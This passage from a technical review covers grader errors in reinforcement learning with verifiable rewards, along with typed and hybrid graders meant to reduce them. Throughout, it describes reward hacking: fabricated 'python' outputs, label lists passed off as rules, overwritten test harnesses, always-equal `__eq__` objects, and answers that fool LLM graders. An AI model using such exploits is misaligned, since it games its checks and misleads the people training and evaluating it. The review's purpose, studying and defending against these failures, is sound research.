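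A false acceptance occurs when a grader passes a wrong answer, and its trigger is the feature of the output that made the grader pass it. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such triggers in an otherwise exact grader. They trained two models for 500 steps to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and measured accuracy on new questions with the exact grader. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6 percent of the questions and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2 percent.

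| Wrong answers that the grader also passed | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any with an error smaller than the right value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Any in an output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any in an output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

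Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when half of all wrong answers were passed at random, and by 16.4 points with a tolerance of 10 percent. With the tolerance, nearly every response passed by about step 50, and the signal disappeared as it does in the group of eight passing responses.

The two trigger words led to different results because training reinforced whole styles of response. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. When it was "python", they wrote a program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

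Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact grader would have given to the outputs that contain a trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than their group, so rewarding the trigger tends to cause a plateau. A negative value can lead to collapse, but only if the trigger is common enough at the start.

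They tested this on 51 three-word phrases, training OLMo once for each. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. But "let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent of initial outputs and did no visible harm, leaving accuracy at 89 percent, while "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent, and accuracy fell to 2 percent. Frequency may not fully explain the difference. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the trained model repeated the prompt over and over, which is an easy behavior to learn.

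The effect also depends on how often the trigger works. When "python" passed wrong answers only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with clean rewards. At 80 percent, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse. Correct answers always passed, so at 50 percent, doing the arithmetic earned more reward than relying on the trigger once the model was right more than half the time. This is a more likely reason for the 50 percent result than the low conditional advantage Gupta and Joshi propose, which depends only on true correctness and so can't change with how often the trigger works.

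Some triggers are hard for a policy to produce. When the grader passed outputs of a certain length, false acceptances mostly stayed below 30 percent because the policy couldn't control its output length precisely. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python", so the trigger that ruined the base model had no effect on it.

The same instruction-trained model did worse with tolerances. Its accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 10⁻⁴, where it stopped improving. The Qwen2.5-Math grader uses this tolerance, which accepts anything within about 0.1 of an answer such as 1043.9201. Egashira and colleagues suggest that when a grader accepts nearly right answers, a model that already produces them gains little reward from improving.

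Narrowing the accepted range did not always help. When the grader accepted errors on only one side of the right value, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models finished with lower accuracy, especially OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided range consistently pushed the models toward overestimates or underestimates. Rounding a reference answer from 1/3 down to 0.33 makes the accepted range slightly lopsided in the same way.

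### Leaky tests with little effect on accuracy

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, rather than artificial ones. Many programs pass MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, but fail a later set of about 105 per problem. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the later set. The comparison used five random seeds and 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and margins before collecting the data.

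The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other copy. On problems outside the training set, graded by the extra tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, and the data make a true gap above 0.75 points unlikely. A loss of 0.75 points would still be a sizable part of the gain from training, which was only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems for either copy.

The evidence that the policy did not learn to exploit the tests is stronger. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. This share did not grow in two other model families, including in runs of 800 steps, although one of those checks could easily have missed a modest rise. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. Only about half of the rewarded failures were real bugs; the rest came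 from problems such as faulty extra tests.

But the flawed tests did reward wrong code directly. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups where any program passed them, the extra tests rejected every passing program, so all the positive advantage went to rejected programs.

The policy could clearly reach these errors, since it made them from the first step, but no single behavior it could reach would pass on every problem. The word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so each reward made the next one more likely. An MBPP test with a gap accepts a particular mistake on a particular problem, and repeating that mistake elsewhere usually earns nothing. In the gap that let through the most wrong programs, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

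In training runs by Huang and colleagues, the reward from a rule-based math grader stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses. The reward from a language model fine-tuned as a grader diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 steps. The rule-based grader rarely accepted wrong answers, and the policy apparently did not learn a general way to make it do so.

### Shortcuts and padded lists

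A fixed program can still be exploited if one shortcut works on many questions. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some labeled eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The grader checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right label to each listed train. A model could therefore pass without finding a rule by listing each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound".

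To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails. GPT-5-nano submitted such lists on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and GPT-5 on one. GPT-5-mini submitted none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 across all 1,000 tasks at its highest. Models that apparently had no RLVR training, such as GPT-4o, submitted none. But those models differ from the GPT-5 models in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published how it trained them.

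A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original check and one with the renamed version. With the original check, the two measures diverged around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe such runs by splitting the accepted outputs in two. Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which they call the hacked share. If the grader never rejects a correct response, accuracy is $p(1-q)$, but the policy is rewarded for $p$ alone. If $p$ rises from 50 to 80 percent while $q$ rises from 20 to 60 percent, the reward grows and accuracy falls from 40 to 32 percent.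 Writing a dot for the rate of change, accuracy falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

They also derive when the hacked share grows. For correct, hacked and rejected responses, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of each group. Under plain gradient ascent on the reward, $q$ grows if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

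The first term measures whether learning to be correct also favors the hacks. It is negative if better reasoning makes hacks less likely, which can keep the hacked share down. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, because hacks that are already common contribute more to the update. In the paper's simulations, accuracy rose when the hacked share started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50 percent.

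In their test with a language model, the task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, like a parser that reads only part of an answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints, so it didn't have to discover on its own that it could copy them.

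When a grader passes wrong answers during reinforcement learning, its verdicts can't reveal the error. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) likewise found that reward could stay high while strict correctness stayed low in small simulations with deliberately faulty math and code graders.

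*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of hedged answers. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features that caused an access-control system to allow or block a request. The true causes can be computed exactly, so the researchers could compare the training reward with a true score for every answer. When they rewarded only recall, which ignores extra items, the reward reached 0.974 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692, and the average list grew from 6.1 to 7.4 features. A second lenient reward, based on whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to 0.871.

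### How quickly training finds a rare exploit

In Rad and colleagues' model, training can't create a behavior whose starting probability is exactly zero. Language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the trigger has to appear during training and then be rewarded often enough to spread.

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, measured how fast a rewarded word spreads through a model's stories. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using one particular word.

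| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that rarity delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The data support this down to about one output in several hundred. The last three percentages match counts of three, two and one in 640 stories, so the true starting rates are uncertain, and the table doesn't cover behavior a thousand times rarer. Each of Egashira and colleagues' main runs had 128,000 outputs. A trigger that appears once in a million outputs has only about a 12 percent chance of appearing in a run of that size.

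EleutherAI got a different result with its Djinn coding problems. Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the insecure and secure graders' rewards grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates how much the model exploited the grader, since many of the differences came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed limited tests.

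The two findings conflict if Prime Intellect's claim means that any rare exploit will soon take over. They are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of trigger. A single word can be added to any story and is rewarded every time. Djinn, by contrast, spreads its exploits over 741 problems, and the policy has to work out from hints which of the 26 types applies, so a reward for one exploit gives the policy little information about the next problem.

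Exploitation also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Gupta and Joshi report similar variation elsewhere. In one study, two of eight models learned to overwrite a test harness through reinforcement learning alone. In another, policies exploited six of eight biases planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 steps.

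Task difficulty also affects how fast an exploit spreads. Prime Intellect also rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that had to meet up to nine formatting rules. The word spread to half the outputs in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy all the rules at once, which it almost never managed, and in 77 steps when it could improve gradually on seven of them. The pattern should be stronger with pass-or-fail graders, because an exploit may be the only response that passes on a question the policy can't solve. More than 90 percent of the shortcuts Helff and colleagues counted were in the harder half of their tasks.

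### Which weaknesses a policy can reach

Nobody has trained models against each of the weak comparisons in this report, but the findings suggest how the results would differ. They would depend on how easily a policy reaches the trigger and whether the trigger gets more reward than an honest attempt.

| Weakness | Trigger | How a policy reaches it | Gain over an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose tolerance | A near-miss number | Ordinary calculation errors | Avoids the need for precision |
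| Percentage option | An answer 100 times too large | Ordinary unit errors | Little, since the digits must be right |
| Deleted units | The right number with a wrong unit | Ordinary slips | Little, for the same reason |
| Any-match rule | A second answer | Ordinary hedging | Large when the policy is unsure |
| Tolerance above the expected values | An array of zeros | Incomplete programs | Large, but only on some tasks |
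| Equality override | An object with its own `__eq__` | A rare idea for most models | Passes any test that relies on `==` |

A policy produces near-miss numbers without having to discover them, so a loose tolerance can affect training from the first step. The size of the effect depends on the dataset's answers. When they are decimals, many outputs fall just inside the accepted range. Off-by-one errors pass only when the reference answer is large, so a policy that learned to add 1 to everything would fail all the questions with smaller answers.

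Answers that are wrong by a factor of 100 or have the wrong units earn the same reward as correct ones. Training therefore doesn't particularly favor these errors, but it won't remove them either.

A policy can easily learn to name a second answer, and doing so earns more reward on average. In the earlier example, it raised the chance of passing from 50 to 80 percent. If half of the responses in a large group name one answer and half name both, the average advantage is about −0.31 for responses with one answer and +0.31 for those with two. Unlike exploiting a leaky test, naming a second answer works on every question where the policy is unsure, so this is the weakness in written answers that is most likely to grow.

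The starting frequency of an equality override is hard to estimate because it varies so much between models. In the Python puzzle evaluation, exploits of all kinds made up 0.2 percent of attempts by Phi-4 and 4.6 percent by Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The first rate is close to the rate for "Tuesday", and the second is between the rates for "Midnight" and "Forgotten". The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks, and another exploit may spread first, as happened in Hu and colleagues' training runs.

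If overrides did spread, they would probably do more damage than hedging. A policy that hedges still gives its best guess, and it has to keep solving problems to include the right answer in its list. An always-equal object replaces the answer, and the same five lines pass test after test. The closest precedent is therefore the "python" trigger, which left almost no correct answers.

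## Stricter comparison without rejecting correct answers

Deleting a loose rule from a grader usually makes it reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose that $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers in a model's outputs pass only because of one equivalence rule. Without the rule, the grader makes $c$ more false rejections and $w$ fewer false acceptances. Deleting a rule can't improve both error rates, because it only shrinks the set of accepted answers.

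For a rule that ignores a final period, $c$ is large and $w$ is close to zero, so the rule should stay. Other rules, such as deleting units, are harder to judge because the balance between $c$ and $w$ differs from question to question. A grader that is given each question's expected answer type can apply such a rule only where it is valid.

### Comparison by declared type

The dataset can store a type with each reference answer, along with details such as the unit, the precision or the required form. The grader then chooses its comparison based on the reference alone, so the model's output can't trigger a looser one.

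```text
compare(answer, ref):
    s = tidy(answer)     # outer spaces, math delimiters, a final period

    if ref.type is integer or decimal:
        x = read_number(s, ref.unit)
        if x is unreadable: return NO_VERDICT
        if ref.type is integer: return x == ref.value
        return abs(x - ref.value) <= ref.half_unit_in_last_place

    if ref.type is expression:
        e = read_expression(s, ref.variables)
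        if e is unreadable: return NO_VERDICT
        return is_zero(e - ref.value) and has_form(e, ref.form)

    if ref.type is set:
        items = split_list(s)
        return every item equals some element of ref.value
           and every element of ref.value equals some item

    if ref.type is text:
        return lowercase(s) in ref.accepted_wordings
```

`read_number` uses exact fractions instead of floats and accepts commas only between groups of three digits. It converts the answer's unit to the declared unit, or assumes the declared unit if the answer has none. Both reading functions must match the whole string, so "12 or 6" can't be read as an integer. `NO_VERDICT` earns no credit, but the grader counts it separately from a fail. If that count is high, the grader's author should repair the parser, not loosen the comparison.

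The table compares this grader with a permissive one that combines rules from earlier sections. The permissive grader deletes units and accepts a number if it matches the reference, or the reference multiplied or divided by 100, within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It accepts expressions whose difference from the reference is zero, compares other answers as strings, and passes a list if any item matches. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three of the correct answers as examples that a rule-based grader wrongly rejected.

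| Reference and declared type | Answer | Correct? | By type | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12000, integer | 12,001 | no | fail | pass |
| 6.46 days, two decimals | 84/13 days | yes | pass | fail |
| 0.5 kg, one decimal | 500 g | yes | pass | fail |
| 0.5 kg, one decimal | 0.5 g | no | fail | pass |
| $(x-2)(x-3)$, factored expression | $x^2-5x+6$ | no | fail | pass |
| $\{2^{-2/3}, 8\}$, set | $8,\ 1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ | yes | pass | pass |
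| $\{2^{-2/3}, 8\}$, set | 8 | no | fail | pass |
| "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", text | stopped | yes | fail | fail |

These rows were chosen to show where the two graders differ, so they can't be used to estimate error rates. They do show that a grader can be both stricter on wrong answers and more lenient on correct ones. The permissive grader rejects 84/13, which is about 6.4615, because its tolerance allows a difference of only 0.00065 from 6.46. The typed grader accepts it because the reference is given to two decimals.

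Neither grader accepts "stopped". Somebody could add it to the accepted wordings, but another model might write "the one that has stopped". The problem is worse in the sciences. The rules for human annotators in *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer and accept both technical and everyday names in biology. A list of accepted wordings can cover common pairs like these, but not every valid description of a mechanism.

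Declaring types also takes work, and a program can't always infer them from the reference answer. The string 0.33 might be an exact decimal or a rounded 1/3. A language model could propose the declarations and a person could check a sample. Each question needs only one declaration, so the work doesn't grow when training produces thousands of responses to the same questions. But a wrong declaration causes the same error every time, so declarations need testing on known right and wrong answers, like the rest of the grader.

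### Letting a model review the rejections

The more common remedy keeps the rules unchanged and uses a language model to recheck only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. The model can recognize, for example, that 45° equals π/4 in a question about an angle.

Huang and colleagues tested several reviewers that run after Math-Verify, using answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table converts the reviewers' precision and recall into counts for every 1,000 correct answers in each dataset.

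| Grader | DeepScaleR: correct accepted | DeepScaleR: wrong accepted | Skywork-OR1: correct accepted | Skywork-OR1: wrong accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math-Verify alone | 935 | 5 | 877 | 11 |
| + DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 968 | 14 | 903 | 44 |
| + the same model, fine-tuned as a grader | 973 | 17 | 933 | 40 |
| + xVerify-3B | 977 | 8 | 958 | 11 |

On DeepScaleR, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer recovered 33 correct answers but accepted about 9 more wrong ones. This nearly tripled the number of false acceptances, though precision fell only from 99.5 to 98.6 percent. On Skywork-OR1, the same reviewer added more wrong answers than correct ones. The small counts are rough, but the increase in false acceptances on Skywork-OR1 is large enough to take seriously.

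Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with each grader. With the untrained reviewer, the average score on six math benchmarks peaked at 57.3 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for the rules alone, but training took 25.7 percent longer. A different reviewer, general-verifier, improved the result on Skywork-OR1 from 58.7 to 60.6 percent. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepted only 47 percent of correct answers, general-verifier raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.4 to 45.0 percent, a gain of about seven of the benchmark's 198 questions.

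The fine-tuned reviewer was more accurate than its base model on the rejected answers, but training with it gave worse results. It is the grader from the previous section whose reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. The policy's best score on DeepScaleR was 55.6 percent, barely above the score from training with the rules. On GPQA-Diamond it ended at 35.9 percent, slightly below its score before training.

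Huang and colleagues also attacked the reviewers directly, using 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. An opening that said the answer was correct fooled the fine-tuned reviewer 35 percent of the time and xVerify-3B 0.2 percent of the time. None of the six attacks reported in most detail fooled xVerify-3B on more than 1.1 percent of problems. xVerify returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, which leaves less text for an attack to influence. In a training run with xVerify-3B as the reviewer, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

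The untrained reviewer behind the 2.3-point gain was also easy to fool: four of those six kinds of attack succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover these attacks. The gain is therefore good evidence that rejecting correct answers was limiting training, but it gives little reason to think the same reviewer would be safe with a stronger policy.

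### TinyV and xVerify

Xu and colleagues built their reviewer, TinyV, after examining 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based grader called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5 percent of the rejected answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of those judged correct found one mistake. Calculating the grader's false rejection rate would also require the number of correct answers it accepted.

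TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answers only "True" or "False", and it added 6 percent to the time per training step. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

Average scores rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of this came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each:

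| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With TinyV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

Without HardVerify-Math, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. These may be too low, since Xu and colleagues graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which would have rejected some of the answer forms that TinyV had rewarded. The HardVerify-Math gain may be too high, since a language model graded that benchmark and could share some of TinyV's leniency.

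Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false acceptance rate is unreported. The training labels give some reason for concern. Xu and colleagues' list of wrongful rejections includes "x^1, x^2" for a reference of "x_1, x_2", although the first pair is powers of one variable and the second is two different variables. It also includes `p(x)` for `P(x)`. A reviewer that learns to accept such differences repeats the errors of the string rules that treat R and r as the same.

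*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on labeled responses to math, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. It defines equivalence separately for mathematics, ordinary language and symbols, much like a typed comparison, but the models learn to judge equivalence from examples instead of applying those rules. On the test set, the 3-billion-parameter version agreed with the human-checked labels on 97.3 percent of answers, compared with 65.9 percent for Math-Verify. Much of that gap comes from question types Math-Verify was not built for; on math questions alone, the figures were 96.2 and 86.7 percent.

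Gupta and Joshi found that this advantage shrank to 0.8 points when xVerify replaced Math-Verify as the reward in training. Many of the extra answers a better grader grades correctly may have little effect on training, for instance because other responses in the same group already earned a reward for the same solution. Graders can also be less accurate on new questions. Li and colleagues had experts label about 4,000 responses in four subjects, and the best xVerify model scored 96.5 percent in chemistry but 89.1 percent overall. With about 1,000 questions per subject, its scores in the other subjects imply roughly 79 percent in mathematics. In general, they found that specialized graders missed valid variants of the correct answer, while general-purpose models accepted more of these variants but also more wrong answers.

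A large general model is accurate but expensive to use as a grader throughout training. GPT-4o matched the labels on 96.4 percent of Chen and colleagues' 6,122 test answers at a cost of $13.09, or $20.15 if it reasoned first. Each training step in Huang and colleagues' runs produced 8,192 responses, and judging all of them at the lower price would cost about $18 a step, or almost $9,000 over 500 steps. Reviewing only the rejections would cost less.

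### What a second chance does to the error rates

A hybrid grader accepts everything the rules accept, plus whatever the reviewer adds. It therefore can't have a lower false acceptance rate than the rules alone. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rules' false acceptance and false rejection rates, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the reviewer's rates on the answers that the rules rejected. The combined rates are

$$a_{\text{hybrid}}=a+(1-a)\,a_2, \qquad b_{\text{hybrid}}=b\,b_2.$$

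Even a perfect reviewer, with $a_2=0$, leaves false acceptances unchanged, because it never sees the wrong answers that the rules passed. Adding a reviewer therefore can't fix a loose tolerance or an any-match rule.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. A language model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. If the judge made errors at the same rates on the answers the rules rejected, the hybrid would reject only 1.7 percent of correct answers but accept 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The quantity $J$ from the previous section, which measures how well a reward separates correct from wrong answers, would drop from 0.90 for the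 rules alone to 0.65 for the hybrid.

Adding a reviewer raises $J$ only if

$$b\,(1-b_2)>(1-a)\,a_2,$$

that is, if the share of all correct answers it recovers exceeds the share of all wrong answers it lets in. The MATH-500 judge fails this test, with 8.7 percent against 33.6 percent. Huang and colleagues' untrained reviewer passes it on DeepScaleR, recovering about 3.3 percent of correct answers and letting in about 1 percent of wrong ones, if the share of correct answers among the rejections is estimated as before. The test covers only random errors. A reviewer that "{" can fool may satisfy it at the start of training and still ruin the run.

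Requiring both graders to pass an answer has the opposite effect, accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more correct ones. If their errors are independent, two graders with false acceptance rates $p$ and $q$ both accept only a share $pq$ of wrong answers. With the two MATH-500 graders, about 25 percent of correct answers would fail at least one of them.

A model can also review rejections without overturning any of them. Cai and colleagues use a small model to recheck some of the rules' rejections and estimate the false rejection rate, then adjust the size of the training updates to compensate. Gupta and Joshi put the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward at 1.2 to 2.8 points. The recheck can't cause a rejected wrong answer to be rewarded, although a model that accepts too many wrong answers would still distort the estimate. The method also assumes that every correct answer is equally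 likely to be rejected, which is untrue if the rules consistently reject correct answers written in a particular way.

### Are rejections the safer error?

One argument for rule-based graders is that they err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Such a rejection gives the policy no new way to earn an undeserved reward, and the policy can often avoid it by changing how it writes. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify would read them. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, false acceptances also did somewhat more damage than false rejections at the same $J$.

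The case for caution is strongest when a grader selects one answer from many. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, randomly reversed 10 percent of verdicts on grade-school math problems. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on those verdicts achieved 91 percent of its usual gain in one run and 106 percent in another. When Hou used the same noisy grader to choose among 32 answers, it lost 43 percent of the possible gain. If only one of the 32 answers is right, reversing 10 percent of verdicts passes about three of the 31 wrong ones, and a random choice among the passing answers is right only about 27 percent of the time. A grader that rejected 10 percent of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones would find the right answer 90 percent of the time.

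Others argue that rejecting correct answers harms training. If four of eight responses are correct and the grader rejects two of them for their notation, GRPO gives those two an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. If it rejects every correct response, the question contributes nothing to training. Early in Xu and colleagues' runs, the rules accepted no response for about 50 percent of questions, while language model judges accepted none for 35 percent. The 15 percent that account for the difference were hard questions that the policy had begun to answer correctly.

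More computation may not make up for this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested small Qwen2.5 models with artificial false acceptances and rejections, and the accuracy gap persisted even when the models generated many more responses per question. Stronger models may be affected more. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify recognized a smaller share of correct answers from long-reasoning models than from weaker ones, apparently because the stronger models solved questions with more complicated answers.

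On a benchmark, rejecting a correct answer makes the model's score wrong. If half of a model's MATH-500 answers were correct, the rule-based grader with Cai and colleagues' error rates would score the model at 44.8 percent, and the language model judge would score it at 58.7 percent. The rule-based score is closer to the true 50 percent, but the grader still penalizes models that write correct answers in unusual forms, as happened on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

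The evidence favors using rules as the first check, then trying to recover the correct answers they reject. Better parsing and declared types can recover many of these without a model judge. A model reviewer is worth adding when rules still reject a large share of correct answers, as in general science, and tests show that the reviewer seldom accepts the policy's own wrong answers. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend rules where they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, hybrids elsewhere, and reviewers that return only a verdict. When a grader is used to choose among many answers, or to train a policy that is good at finding exploits, rejecting a few more correct answers is usually better than accepting wrong ones.

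### Publishing the grader's settings

Because these choices change scores, Xin recommends publishing the grader's name, version, extraction settings and runtime with every result. Naming Math-Verify alone is not enough, because Xin's four configurations accepted anywhere from none to all of the correct answers written in scientific notation, and from none to 75.1 percent of those in boxes. Xin also fixed the version of ANTLR, the software that Math-Verify uses to read LaTeX, because even a parsing dependency can affect results.

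A useful record would also include which answer the grader takes when there are several, its tolerances, the order of its arguments, and what it does after a timeout. For a model reviewer, the record needs the exact model, prompt and sampling settings. Gupta and Joshi add both error rates, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a rate measured before training may not reflect errors that the policy learns to cause.

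They also recommend naming the evaluation grader separately from the training grader. Hou's experiments show why. Some runs rewarded only the format of the response, and Hou at first used the same reward to measure accuracy, which appeared close to 100 percent throughout training. With the exact grader, the two models scored 26.0 and 22.5 percent.
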